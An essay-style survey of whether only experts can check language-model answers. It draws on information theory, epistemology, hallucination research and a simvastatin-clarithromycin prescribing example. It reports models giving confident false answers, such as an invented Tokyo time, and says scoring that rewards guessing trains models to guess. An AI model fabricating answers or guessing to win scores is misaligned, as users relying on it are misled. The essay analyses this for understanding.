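# Information, knowledge and expertise in the debate over who can verify the output of large language models

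## The argument that only experts can check a language model

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them about medicines, contracts, program code and scientific papers, and the answers are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. When a mistake would do harm, someone has to check the answer before acting on it, and people disagree about who can.

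A common view is that only an expert can check a language model's output. On this view, a model supplies information but not knowledge, so readers need their own knowledge of the subject to tell a good answer from a bad one. If that is right, a hospital that lets its doctors use a model needs a specialist to check every answer that matters, and a patient at home should not rely on a model at all.

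### The argument as people make it

A June 2026 column in the Indian business newspaper Mint contains nearly the whole argument. Its author, a technology consultant and venture capitalist, cites no studies, so the column illustrates the reasoning but is not evidence for it.

The columnist describes what language models produce as "fluent, confident output sampled from a probability distribution", and argues that it looks exactly like knowledge to anyone without the relevant expertise. An experienced cardiologist who asks about drug interactions will catch the errors, because the cardiologist has a mental model to test the answer against. A patient who asks the same question gets the same authoritative reply but has nothing to test it against. Similarly, a senior lawyer will notice that a model has invented a precedent, but a junior associate may not. Cross-examining the model does little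 to help novices. The model will often change a wrong answer when the user challenges it, but the user needs some independent knowledge to know what to challenge. The columnist thinks better design will not fix any of this, because the problem comes from what the systems are.

Other writers defend individual steps of the argument. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues had two experts rate the answers that five chatbots gave to health questions in February 2025. They attributed the many poor answers to how chatbots work, saying that chatbots predict likely word sequences and "do not reason or weigh evidence" (quoted in HealthDay, *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics*, 2026). A writer in Scientific American compares the models to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body.

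The claim about expertise also has more academic defenders. The blog essay *No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* argues that genuine expertise becomes more valuable because users cannot follow the process by which modern AI produces its answers. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* offers another version, discussing the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately. The essayist adds that a tool that did could still be wrong. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* applies the claim to the economy and credits much of the recent rise in output per worker to people who built their expertise before AI existed.

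### The four premises

Put in order, the argument has four premises.

1. A language model produces its answers by predicting text.
2. Prediction alone yields information, not knowledge.
3. Only someone who knows the field can tell a sound answer from an unsound one.
4. Experts who review answers do catch the errors.

The conclusion is that professional use of a model is safe if, and only if, an expert reviews the output.

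Premises 1 and 2 are the reason an answer needs a check from outside the model. If the model had knowledge, a reader might take its word, as patients take the word of a good doctor. Premise 3 limits who can do the check and so supports the "only if" in the conclusion. The "if" depends on premise 4. Expert review could be necessary without being enough, since experts might be the only people able to find the errors and still miss many of them.

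Aleksander Tiulkanov turns the argument into a rule for users in a flowchart, reproduced in Capilano University's library guide *AI inaccuracy*. The first question is whether it matters if the output is true. If it doesn't, ChatGPT is safe to use. If it does, the verdict for users who lack the expertise to verify the output is "Unsafe to use ChatGPT". Users who have that expertise must also accept full legal and moral responsibility for "missed inaccuracies". Even then, the verdict is only that use is possible, and they must verify every word and sentence. Tiulkanov thus treats expertise as necessary but not sufficient for safe use when truth matters.

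### An example: simvastatin and clarithromycin

Suppose someone asks a model to suggest an antibiotic for a patient who has mild pneumonia and takes simvastatin, a common statin used to lower cholesterol. The model suggests clarithromycin, which is a reasonable treatment for pneumonia. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) label, *BIAXIN Filmtab (clarithromycin) tablets, for oral use*, lists pneumonia caught outside hospital among the drug's approved uses. But the same label prohibits giving clarithromycin to patients on simvastatin, as does a later generic label that PrescriberPoint reprints.

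The simvastatin label, the FDA's *ZOCOR (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, also rules out the combination. The enzyme CYP3A4 helps clear simvastatin from the body. Clarithromycin strongly inhibits this enzyme, so simvastatin builds up in the blood and the risk of muscle damage rises. In clinical studies of 24,747 patients, about 0.03% of those on 20 mg a day developed this damage, against 0.61% of those on 80 mg. In its severe form, rhabdomyolysis, muscle tissue breaks down and can injure the kidneys, and a few patients have died. According to the label, if a patient cannot do without such an antibiotic, the prescriber should suspend simvastatin until the course is over. The model's answer therefore has at least two possible corrections: the prescriber can choose another antibiotic, or keep clarithromycin and pause simvastatin.

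Four people read the model's answer.

- **The cardiologist** prescribes statins every week and knows their interactions from long practice.
- **The junior doctor** learnt about CYP3A4 at medical school and has not yet met this pair of drugs on a ward.
- **The pharmacist** has a database and types both names into it. The entry that comes up will resemble the decision table by Malone, Horn and colleagues, in *Atorvastatin or Lovastatin or Simvastatin + Clarithromycin*, which sets out how the antibiotic blocks both the enzyme and a transporter that carries the statin into the liver.
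- **The patient** has no medical training. The patient does have the FDA-approved leaflet for simvastatin, which names clarithromycin under the heading "Do not take".

### How a model produces an answer

Premise 1 is a claim about how a language model works. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how an algorithm adjusts the weights during training when the network makes mistakes. Nobody writes rules about antibiotics into the program, so whatever the network has picked up about them is in the weights.

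Text enters the network as tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, while "clarithromycin" may take several. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Say the answer has reached the words "A suitable antibiotic would be". The network might give 46% to the first piece of "amoxicillin", 21% to the first piece of "doxycycline" and 14% to the first piece of "clarithromycin", and spread the rest thinly over everything else. (These figures are invented.)

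A simple procedure called sampling then picks one token, usually at random but with more probable tokens more likely to be chosen. The system adds that token to the text, the network computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the network produces a token that marks the end. With the figures above, about one run in seven would start on "clarithromycin", and the rest of the word would almost certainly follow. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs.

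The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$P(t_1 \dots t_m) = P(t_1) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1) \times \dots \times P(t_m \mid t_1 \dots t_{m-1})$$

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that the same model can predict the next token of a text somebody else wrote or generate a text of its own. Language models commonly give every possible string of tokens, including false ones, a probability above zero.

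The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over a vast body of text and adjust the weights so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. The result, called a base model, continues text, and it may follow a question with another question as readily as with an answer. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, people's ratings of competing answers, and tasks that a program can score automatically, such as mathematics problems. The model still produces one token at a time, but with different probabilities.

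Post-training now accounts for much of what users notice. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI pretrained with less computing power than GPT-4.5 and released in August 2025. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. In the simvastatin case, a model might first write "the patient takes a statin, so check for interactions", and those tokens would change the probability of every drug name that could follow.

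Many systems also let a model send a query to a search engine or call another program, such as a calculator or a drug database, so it need not rely on its weights alone. The system adds the result to the text from which the model predicts its answer. Search engines themselves now work this way. Lo (2026), in *How to know if you can trust an AI's answer to your question*, describes asking Google how much screen time is too much for teenagers and getting a model-written answer where a list of links used to be. With a search tool, the model might have the simvastatin label itself in the text it uses to compose its reply.

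### Hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it makes a fluent statement that is false or has no source, though definitions vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the term for plausible falsehoods, and they mention that it is also commonly used for output with no grounding in the training data or the user's question. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) defines the term more broadly to include unjustified statements, including confident answers where the model should have admitted ignorance.

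Kalai and colleagues asked a language model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

In the simvastatin example, a reply that only recommends clarithromycin is dangerous for this patient but contains no hallucination, since the drug exists and does treat pneumonia. If the reply adds that the two drugs are safe together, that statement is a hallucination. If it says that the patient takes no other medicines, it contradicts the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an intrinsic hallucination. Premises 3 and 4 concern all unsound answers, with or without hallucinations.

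Why models hallucinate is in dispute. Errors can enter in pretraining, in post-training or while the model is generating its answer, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). For pretraining, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound. They divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. Then they use the base model as a judge: it passes a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$. The judge faces a mixture, half valid texts and half random errors, and misclassifies some share of it, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

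$$\mathrm{err} \geq 2 \cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The fraction is tiny where wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for each correct one. The term $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. So a base model that cannot separate valid statements from errors will generate errors, at roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements. Because birthdays follow no pattern, the researchers conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof holds for any model trained to fit the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts word by word.

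Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because of the way developers test models. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a developer who trains for high scores trains the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring. *Incentives or Ontology*, a reply from December 2025, rejects this diagnosis, arguing that better incentives may make guesses rarer but cannot give a model "an internal sense of world, reference, or truth". The Mint columnist, who calls the problem structural, takes a similar view.

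### Where the premises come under test

The account of tokens and training covers most of premise 1, but not whether "predicting text" fully describes what goes on inside the network, or whether prediction excludes understanding, as many who make the argument assume. The section on prediction and understanding examines both questions. Premise 2 depends on the contrast between information and knowledge, which each have their own section. The section on judgement in context is relevant to both premises 2 and 3. It covers decisions that a reader still has to make once the facts are correct, such as whether to change this patient's antibiotic or pause the statin.

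Three sections test premise 3. They cover what makes someone an expert, the kinds of verification, and what a non-expert can check. The pharmacist's database and the patient's leaflet matter most there. Testing premise 4 requires experiments on how often experts catch a model's errors and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. The conclusion also involves law and professional rules, since a profession may require an expert's review so that it can hold someone responsible, regardless of how many errors the review catches.

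## What information is

According to premise 2, a model that only predicts text yields information and not knowledge. People who say this rarely define "information". Engineers and philosophers have, but they disagree about whether a false answer contains any information. The premise is true but trivial on some of their definitions, while on others accepting it means granting the model more than its critics would want to.

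### Information as surprise

The best-known definition of information comes from telephone engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) set out to measure how much a channel such as a telegraph line can carry. The line has to work whichever message the sender picks, so the measure depends only on how many messages are possible and how probable each one is. Shannon called the meaning of the messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

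If a message has probability $p$, the information it carries, now often called its surprisal, is

$$I = -\log_2 p$$

The unit of information is the bit. A message with a probability of one half carries one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. Shannon mostly used entropy, the average information over all possible messages. Entropy is zero only when one message is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

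Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Whichever date it produces, right or wrong, carries $-\log_2(1/365)$, or about 8.5 bits of information. If training had raised the probability of 3 March to 50%, the answer "3 March" would carry one bit, whether or not it was right.

The amount of information in a message does not depend on its meaning. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, points out that a message full of meaning and one that is "pure nonsense" can carry equal amounts. Nonsense can even carry more. Shannon estimated that the structure of English determines roughly half of what people write, so a string of random letters carries about twice as many bits per letter as ordinary prose.

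Shannon also generated text from statistics, picking each new word by opening a book at random, reading until the current word appeared, and writing down the word after it. The output included the sequence "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which Shannon thought not at all unreasonable. Language models do a far more elaborate version of this, and pretraining lowers the average surprisal of the text they train on. A model therefore produces information in Shannon's sense, but so does a machine that prints random letters, so we can't infer from this whether a reader should believe the model's output.

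### Information as a guarantee

Shannon's measure gives an amount of information and leaves out what the information is. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of a 1981 book, objects that content cannot be averaged: there is no average of the news that a grandmother had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married. Dretske wanted a definition of what a particular signal tells its receiver. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

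$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

Here $k$ is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1, and the driver did not already know there was petrol.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. First, suppose the threshold were 0.9. A signal that made each of two facts 0.91 probable would carry the information that each holds, but it might not carry the information that both hold, because their joint probability might be under 0.9. Second, a lower threshold would break what Dretske calls the xerox principle, that a perfect copy of a copy still carries the original information. With a probability of 0.91 at each link, a chain of two links can drop below the threshold. Third, if someone draws a ball unseen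 from a bag of 94 red balls and six white ones, nobody can know from the contents of the bag that the ball is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that anyone has the information that it is.

A model that is right 95% of the time is like a bag with 95 red balls and five white ones. If nothing more is known, none of its answers carry information about the facts, even the correct ones. The same is true of a model that is right 99.9% of the time. The xerox principle makes the problem worse because facts pass through a chain of copies, from an original document to websites, the training text, the weights and then the answer. If each of those four steps independently had a 95% chance of preserving a fact, only about 81% of facts would arrive intact.

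Two details of the definition complicate this verdict. First, the probability applies to a particular signal, so a model that scores 95% overall might still carry information when it answers questions it never gets wrong, such as the capital of France. Second, the answer must depend on the fact in some regular way. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in but none about the room next door, even when both are at the same temperature. Similarly, a model that guesses a birthday correctly carries no information about it, because it could have produced the same date for someone born on another day.

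### Weaker conditions

Dretske argues that a signal can carry information even if error is possible, because some possibilities do not count. He is responding to the objection that hardly anything carries information, since even doctors and textbooks make mistakes. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly go slack, for example, but people who read voltmeters treat the spring as fixed. Dretske calls such background facts channel conditions. Similarly, we call a refrigerator empty even though it contains air and dust.

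The appeal to channel conditions works better for voltmeters than for language models. Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* uses the example of a doorbell. One might treat sound wiring as a channel condition, but children who ring and run away are too common to ignore, so a ringing bell does not guarantee a visitor. Hallucinations raise the same problem. When a model uses a search tool, a reader could perhaps ignore the possibility that the official source is a forgery, but not the possibility that the model misreports it, unless that almost never happens.

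Other philosophers would drop the requirement of certainty. Suppes, in *Probability and information* (1983), argued that random errors persist whatever people do to remove them, so a theory of observation has to accept them as irreducible. Scarantino builds a full alternative, in which a signal carries information about a state of affairs whenever it changes the probability of that state, given the background data. The amount is

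$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{state} \mid \text{signal, background})}{P(\text{state} \mid \text{background})}$$

Suppose a junior lawyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a higher court has overturned a ruling. A model that is right 95% of the time, whether or not a ruling has been overturned, answers that this one has. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to 89%, and the answer carries about 1.6 bits of positive information about that possibility. Scarantino thinks a full description of a signal's content should include both the change in probability and the final probability. The lawyer needs the final probability most, because an 11% chance of error is a good reason to look the case up before citing it.

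Scarantino's account fits the way scientists talk about alarm calls and facial expressions, which are informative without being infallible. On this account, receiving information no longer guarantees knowledge, so a source can inform people without giving them knowledge. A defender of premise 2 might welcome that possibility, but it applies to every fallible source, including human experts.

### Information as true content

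Dretske and Scarantino treat an answer like an instrument reading, as evidence of something else. A sentence also has a meaning of its own, and philosophers disagree about whether that meaning must be true to count as information. In a 1952 theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap held that it need not be. They measured a sentence's information by how improbable the sentence is, so a sentence that rules out more possibilities contains more information. A contradiction rules out every possibility, so it gets an infinite score. They accepted this result, calling a contradiction "too informative to be true".

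Luciano Floridi took this result as a sign that the theory had gone wrong. In *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?* (2005), he argues that well-formed and meaningful data count as semantic information only if they are also true. On this definition, a hallucinated court case is not information. Dretske agrees about falsehoods, comparing false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. Floridi's definition is easier to satisfy than Dretske's, though, because it sets no condition on the reliability of the source, so a correct answer from a model that is usually wrong still counts as information.

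Not everyone accepts Floridi's requirement that information be true. Angere (2012), in *Review of Luciano Floridi, The Philosophy of Information*, finds his two arguments for it too weak. A false statement can also be more useful than a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend, who would do better with the false statement "There will be 201 people" than with the true statement "There will be between 100 and 200 people." Floridi can allow for this by separating informativeness from information. Likewise, someone checking a model's answer may find that it fails the truth requirement but is still good enough to use.

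In the simvastatin case, the bare recommendation of clarithromycin for pneumonia is information by Floridi's definition, even though it is dangerous for this patient. The false assurance that clarithromycin and simvastatin are safe together has a surprisal like any other sentence, and Bar-Hillel and Carnap would say it has content, but for Dretske and Floridi it carries no information that the drugs are safe. If the model instead correctly warns against the combination, Floridi would call the warning information whoever reads it. For Dretske, the warning carries no information about the interaction to the cardiologist, who already knew about it. It could carry that information to the patient, but only if warnings of this kind are never wrong. On Scarantino's account, the patient learns something from the warning as long as it makes the danger more probable.

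### What "only information" concedes

People who call a model's output "only information" mean to play it down, and they doubt that it is true. In Floridi's sense of "information", though, they would be saying that it is true.

Saying that models supply information in Dretske's sense would concede even more. Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information. If a model's answer carried the information that two drugs interact, and that information caused a patient to believe they do, the patient would know it without an expert's help. The patient would not need to be a discerning reader either. Dretske allows that a gullible person who would believe almost any story about elephants in the garden still knows they are there on seeing them. Dretske had perception in mind, and applying the theory to written answers is a further step. But anyone who takes that step and holds that models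 supply information has given up much of the reason for premise 3.

The argument works better with Bar-Hillel and Carnap's weaker sense, in which information is content that may be true or false. Premise 2 then becomes the modest claim that a model produces meaningful statements with no guarantee that they are true. That is hard to deny, but it is also true of a textbook or a patient leaflet, and few people conclude that only a specialist may rely on those. Calling both a leaflet and a model's answer "information" hides the difference in how often each is wrong and how easily a reader can find out.

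### The hierarchy of data, information, knowledge and wisdom

Information science has its own version of the contrast, usually drawn as a pyramid with data at the bottom and wisdom at the top. Russell Ackoff, a management consultant, set it out in a 1988 address published in 1989. Frické (2019) quotes Ackoff's definitions in *The Knowledge Pyramid*. Data are symbols that represent observed properties, such as the daily temperatures from a weather station. Information is data processed to answer questions that begin with words like "who", "where" or "how many". Knowledge is know-how, which turns information into instructions and makes it possible to control a system.

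Ackoff put understanding above knowledge, but most later versions of the hierarchy leave it out. Bernstein, in *The Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Hierarchy and its Antithesis*, explains understanding as the ability to assess and correct errors, and wisdom as the ability to see and evaluate the long-term consequences of an act. Bernstein notes that Ackoff was writing mainly for managers. Ackoff also estimated that the human mind is on average 40% data, 30% information, 20% knowledge, 10% understanding and virtually no wisdom, but these figures seem to Frické to have no basis.

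The hierarchy spread widely with little examination. In *The wisdom hierarchy*, Rowley (2007) reviewed popular textbooks and described it as one of the field's "taken-for-granted" models, which authors often use without stating it. The meanings of its terms are also unsettled. Frické cites a survey of 45 researchers that collected 130 definitions of data, information and knowledge.

Frické's criticism goes further. The earlier article *The knowledge pyramid* called the hierarchy "unsound and methodologically undesirable". In the later article, Frické argues that data do not come first, because it takes theory to infer a voltage from the position of a needle. Frické also argues that some information cannot come from data, because "All rattlesnakes are dangerous" is information, but no number of observed rattlesnakes entails it.

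Premise 2 depends on the step from information to knowledge, and Frické's objection to that step depends on what "knowledge" means. If it means knowing that something is so, then on some views it is much the same as information, and there is hardly a step between them. If it means know-how, as it did for Ackoff, it is unclear how information becomes knowledge. Information can improve a cyclist's cornering, but it is hard to name any information a person needs in order to ride a bicycle.

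The popular contrast between information and knowledge probably did not come from Ackoff's hierarchy, since T. S. Eliot was already asking in 1934 where the knowledge was that we had lost in information. Still, the idea that knowledge is a higher grade of information closely matches the pyramid, and summaries such as *Data, Information, Knowledge, and Wisdom* have brought Ackoff's levels to a wide audience.

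The hierarchy cannot support premise 2. A model that explains how to pause a statin during a course of antibiotics has turned information into instructions, which is what Ackoff thought knowledge makes possible. Ackoff also drew the line between people and machines at wisdom, which requires judgement and which "man will never be able to assign to automata". Frické thinks computers can, in some sense, record and manipulate the three levels below wisdom.

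Floridi's later work offers a better basis for the contrast. He argues that true information becomes knowledge when it belongs to a network of questions and answers that correctly accounts for it. Unlike someone who has only memorised the warning, the cardiologist can explain why the two drugs interact. But a model can often produce the explanation too, so premise 2 needs a further argument that producing an explanation is not enough to count as having one.

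## What knowledge is and whether a model has it

Premise 2 denies that a model has knowledge, and whether that is right depends on what knowledge requires. Most philosophers agree that to know something, a person must believe it, it must be true, and the person must not be right by luck. They disagree about what else knowledge requires. On some accounts, a system that only predicts text can know a good deal, while on others it could answer every question correctly and still know nothing.

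### Justified true belief and Gettier's objection

The traditional account says that knowledge is justified true belief. Hila (2024) points out in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that these three conditions are independent. A juror can have excellent evidence for a wrong verdict, and a gambler can be right about a horse with no evidence. Justification is supposed to connect the belief to the truth, so that the believer is not just lucky.

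In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that a justified true belief can fail to be knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) give a well-known case of the same kind. A walker sees what looks exactly like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a woolly dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight behind a hill in the same field. The walker's belief is true, and what the walker saw justifies it. Still, the walker doesn't seem to know that there is a sheep in the field, because the real sheep had nothing to do with the belief.

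A model with a search tool can be right in the same way. Suppose the patient who takes simvastatin asks whether it is safe with clarithromycin, and the model queries a medical site that is almost never wrong. But someone at the site has filed the label of lovastatin, a closely related drug, under simvastatin's name. The lovastatin label also rules out clarithromycin, so the model correctly warns against the combination and cites the site. Relying on that site is normally a good way to get such things right. But if the misfiled label had belonged to a statin that clarithromycin hardly affects, the model would have told the patient that the combination was safe.

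The lovastatin case differs from a lucky guess. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reports that a commercial model, asked in October 2024 for the time in Tokyo, replied that it was 3:47 p.m. The model had no access to a clock, and it withdrew the answer when challenged. If it had happened to be 3:47 in Tokyo, the answer would have been true but unjustified, so the traditional account would correctly imply that the model did not know the time. The traditional account gets the lovastatin case wrong, because the justification there is as good as most people ever get from a reference work.

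Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the traditional account, and other philosophers have found counterexamples to them. Psychologists have found that ordinary people see clear ignorance in some Gettier cases and clear knowledge in others. So the claim that models have no knowledge does not rest on an agreed test. We can still ask how well a model meets each of the traditional conditions.

### Whether a model has beliefs

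The truth condition is easier for a model to meet than the belief condition, since much of what it produces is true. DeVilling holds that models have no beliefs, only states that work somewhat like knowledge, and evaluates their statements as knowledge claims without attributing minds to them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes researchers who speak of "instrumental knowledge" to avoid confusing a model's abilities with human mental states. According to the review, Goddu and colleagues go further and say that models "don't know anything" in the human sense, because they generate language without a grounded grasp of meaning or truth.

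Much depends on what a belief is. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the problem in two: whether a model has internal states that represent the world, and whether it is disposed to act on them. They go through several philosophical theories of representation and argue that models satisfy key conditions in them. (The next section covers the evidence for internal models of the world.)

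Interpretationist philosophers would look only at behaviour. They hold that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into an experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas. The uncertain fact was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or whether one version of a social science experiment would produce a higher average result than another. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

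If a model has a belief about whether a patient is ill, a single number should lie behind all 16 outputs. Smolin and Wilder call this number $z$, the model's degree of belief, which runs from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assume that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = a_j + b_j \log \frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are fixed for each decision. In other words, the probability of a "yes" moves steadily with the strength of the belief, and each decision has its own tipping point.

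Suppose $z$ is 0.4 for some patient. If the instructions are to test anyone whose risk is above 33%, the model should recommend a test. It should also accept a bet at two to one that the patient is ill, which is worth taking whenever the chance of winning is above one in three. If a model regularly recommends the test but turns down the bet, it is hard to explain both choices by one belief.

Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of comparisons correctly and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

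For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that the most capable models have beliefs, at least about uncertain yes-or-no questions. It will not persuade someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness or a body. It also does not show that the models know anything, because a model could give 16 perfectly consistent outputs about a patient and be wrong about the disease.

### Five definitions of knowledge

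Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Let $p$ be a statement such as "the platypus is a mammal".

- **Coherent true belief.** The philosopher Crispin Sartwell argues that knowledge is just true belief, provided that the belief is more than an isolated guess. A model knows $p$ if $p$ is true and the model believes it in a way that fits its other beliefs.
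- **Justified true belief.** A model knows $p$ if $p$ is true, the model believes it, and the belief is justified.
- **Knowledge as primitive.** Timothy Williamson holds that nobody can break knowledge down into belief plus other ingredients. Researchers would then have to look for a state of knowing $p$ in the model, instead of checking off conditions.
- **Belief from intellectual virtue.** For Linda Zagzebski, a true belief is knowledge if it comes from an intellectual virtue, such as care with evidence.
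- **Belief that supports correct predictions.** On a definition that Fierro and colleagues draw from J. L. Austin, a model knows $p$ if $p$ is true and believing it helps the model to get other things right.

Zagzebski's definition is partly a response to Gettier. In one of her examples, a judge follows an impeccable procedure and convicts the wrong man, but a mix-up then sends the guilty man to prison instead. The right person is in prison, but not because of the judge's good work. Similarly, a careful thinker who reaches the truth by accident does not know it, because the care has to be the reason for the success. By this definition, the model that found the misfiled lovastatin label did not have knowledge.

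Fierro and colleagues use the platypus to show that Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, can know something on one definition and not on another. In this illustration, which uses invented answers, a model consistently answers that the platypus is a mammal. This belief helps it to answer correctly that platypuses feed their young on milk, and to get similar questions right. But it also answers that platypuses lay eggs and that no mammal lays eggs. On the predictive definition, the model knows that the platypus is a mammal, because the belief helps it to answer other questions. On the coherence definition it doesn't, and neither do the many schoolchildren who believe the same things, because these beliefs about platypuses, mammals and eggs can't all be true.

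The choice of definition has practical consequences in the pneumonia case. A model might warn against taking simvastatin with clarithromycin when asked whether the two drugs interact, yet suggest clarithromycin when the question is about treating pneumonia and simvastatin is only a detail. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions findings of this kind, in which models have encoded the information they need for a task but fail because they rely on prior associations. A quiz on drug interactions would show that the model has the right belief, but a doctor who wants a safe prescription needs something closer to the predictive definition, which requires knowledge to carry over to new questions.

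Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists, and distinguished whether language models know things in practice from whether they could in theory. On the question of practice, 54% of the philosophers said that models do not know things and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31% saying that models do not know things and 34% that they do. The remaining 35% of each group gave neither answer.

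The survey dates from 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones its respondents knew. A more recent survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), collected complete answers from 303 researchers in fields from machine learning to neuroscience. Only 29% regarded current language systems as intelligent. But intelligence differs from knowledge. The respondents most often agreed on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria for intelligence, and someone can know thousands of facts without being good at any of the three. Neither survey can settle whether models know things, but almost half of the philosophers in the 2024 survey were unwilling to go as far as people who state premise 2 as a plain fact.

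### Reliabilism and two grades of knowledge

If a model has beliefs, they could be justified under the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory, reliabilism, even if the model has no mind that weighs reasons. On this theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's examples include perception, memory and good reasoning. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable or how it works. A toddler who sees a cat can know that it is there without a theory of vision.

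Reliabilism sets a weaker requirement than Dretske's theory of information, under which a signal must make the fact certain. Goldman counts a belief as justified if the process that produced it mostly yields truths. A model that is right about common drug interactions 99% of the time might therefore have justified beliefs about them.

It is hard, however, to say which process we should measure. To use invented figures, the same model might be right 99% of the time about common interactions, 70% of the time about rare ones and almost never about the birthdays of obscure people. All of these answers come from next-token prediction, so measuring the reliability of prediction in general gives a middling figure that describes none of the three. Human memory raises the same problem, since most people remember their own address better than the names of strangers at a party. If we measure each kind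 of answer separately, a model may know about common interactions but not about birthdays, so it is too sweeping to say either that models have knowledge or that they have none.

Many philosophers think that reliability alone is too weak a standard for knowledge. Ernest Sosa distinguishes between animal knowledge, which is true belief from a reliable ability, and reflective knowledge, which also requires awareness that one's way of forming the belief is reliable. Hila illustrates the difference with transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite sets. Someone may accept that such numbers exist because mathematicians have a proof, but only someone who follows the proof step by step and sees why the conclusion holds has reflective knowledge.

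Hila grants models a kind of animal knowledge, since they learn from data and generalise from it, but denies them reflective knowledge. Hila argues that a model has no access to the reasons why its beliefs are well founded. It also has no access to the facts themselves, because it cannot evaluate evidence and depends on data that people have selected. Hila sees the persistence of hallucinations as a sign of both failings. On this view, models pass on what people have already justified, and people must validate anything new before it counts as knowledge.

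Part of this is now out of date. A model that opens the simvastatin label or runs a program to test its own code has more contact with evidence than one that answers from its weights. "Passing on" is also a poor description of writing a new mathematical proof, since nobody had justified the result before the model did.

Hila's distinction also has awkward consequences for people. The cardiologist knows that a high dose of simvastatin carries a greater risk of muscle damage, but probably has not examined the records of the 24,747 patients behind the figures on the label. Hila accepts that people can fully justify only a small part of what they know. Engineers rely on equations they may not have derived, and commuters rely on engineers whenever they cross a bridge. Hila therefore asks people to apply the reflective standard in their own field and to monitor the reliability of their sources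 elsewhere.

If so, the requirement falls on the community. Somebody has to understand why CYP3A4 matters, and somebody has to have examined the trials, but it doesn't follow that such a person must check each answer. A pharmacist who types both drug names into a good database also relies on other people's reflective knowledge, and premise 3 needs a further reason why that is not good enough.

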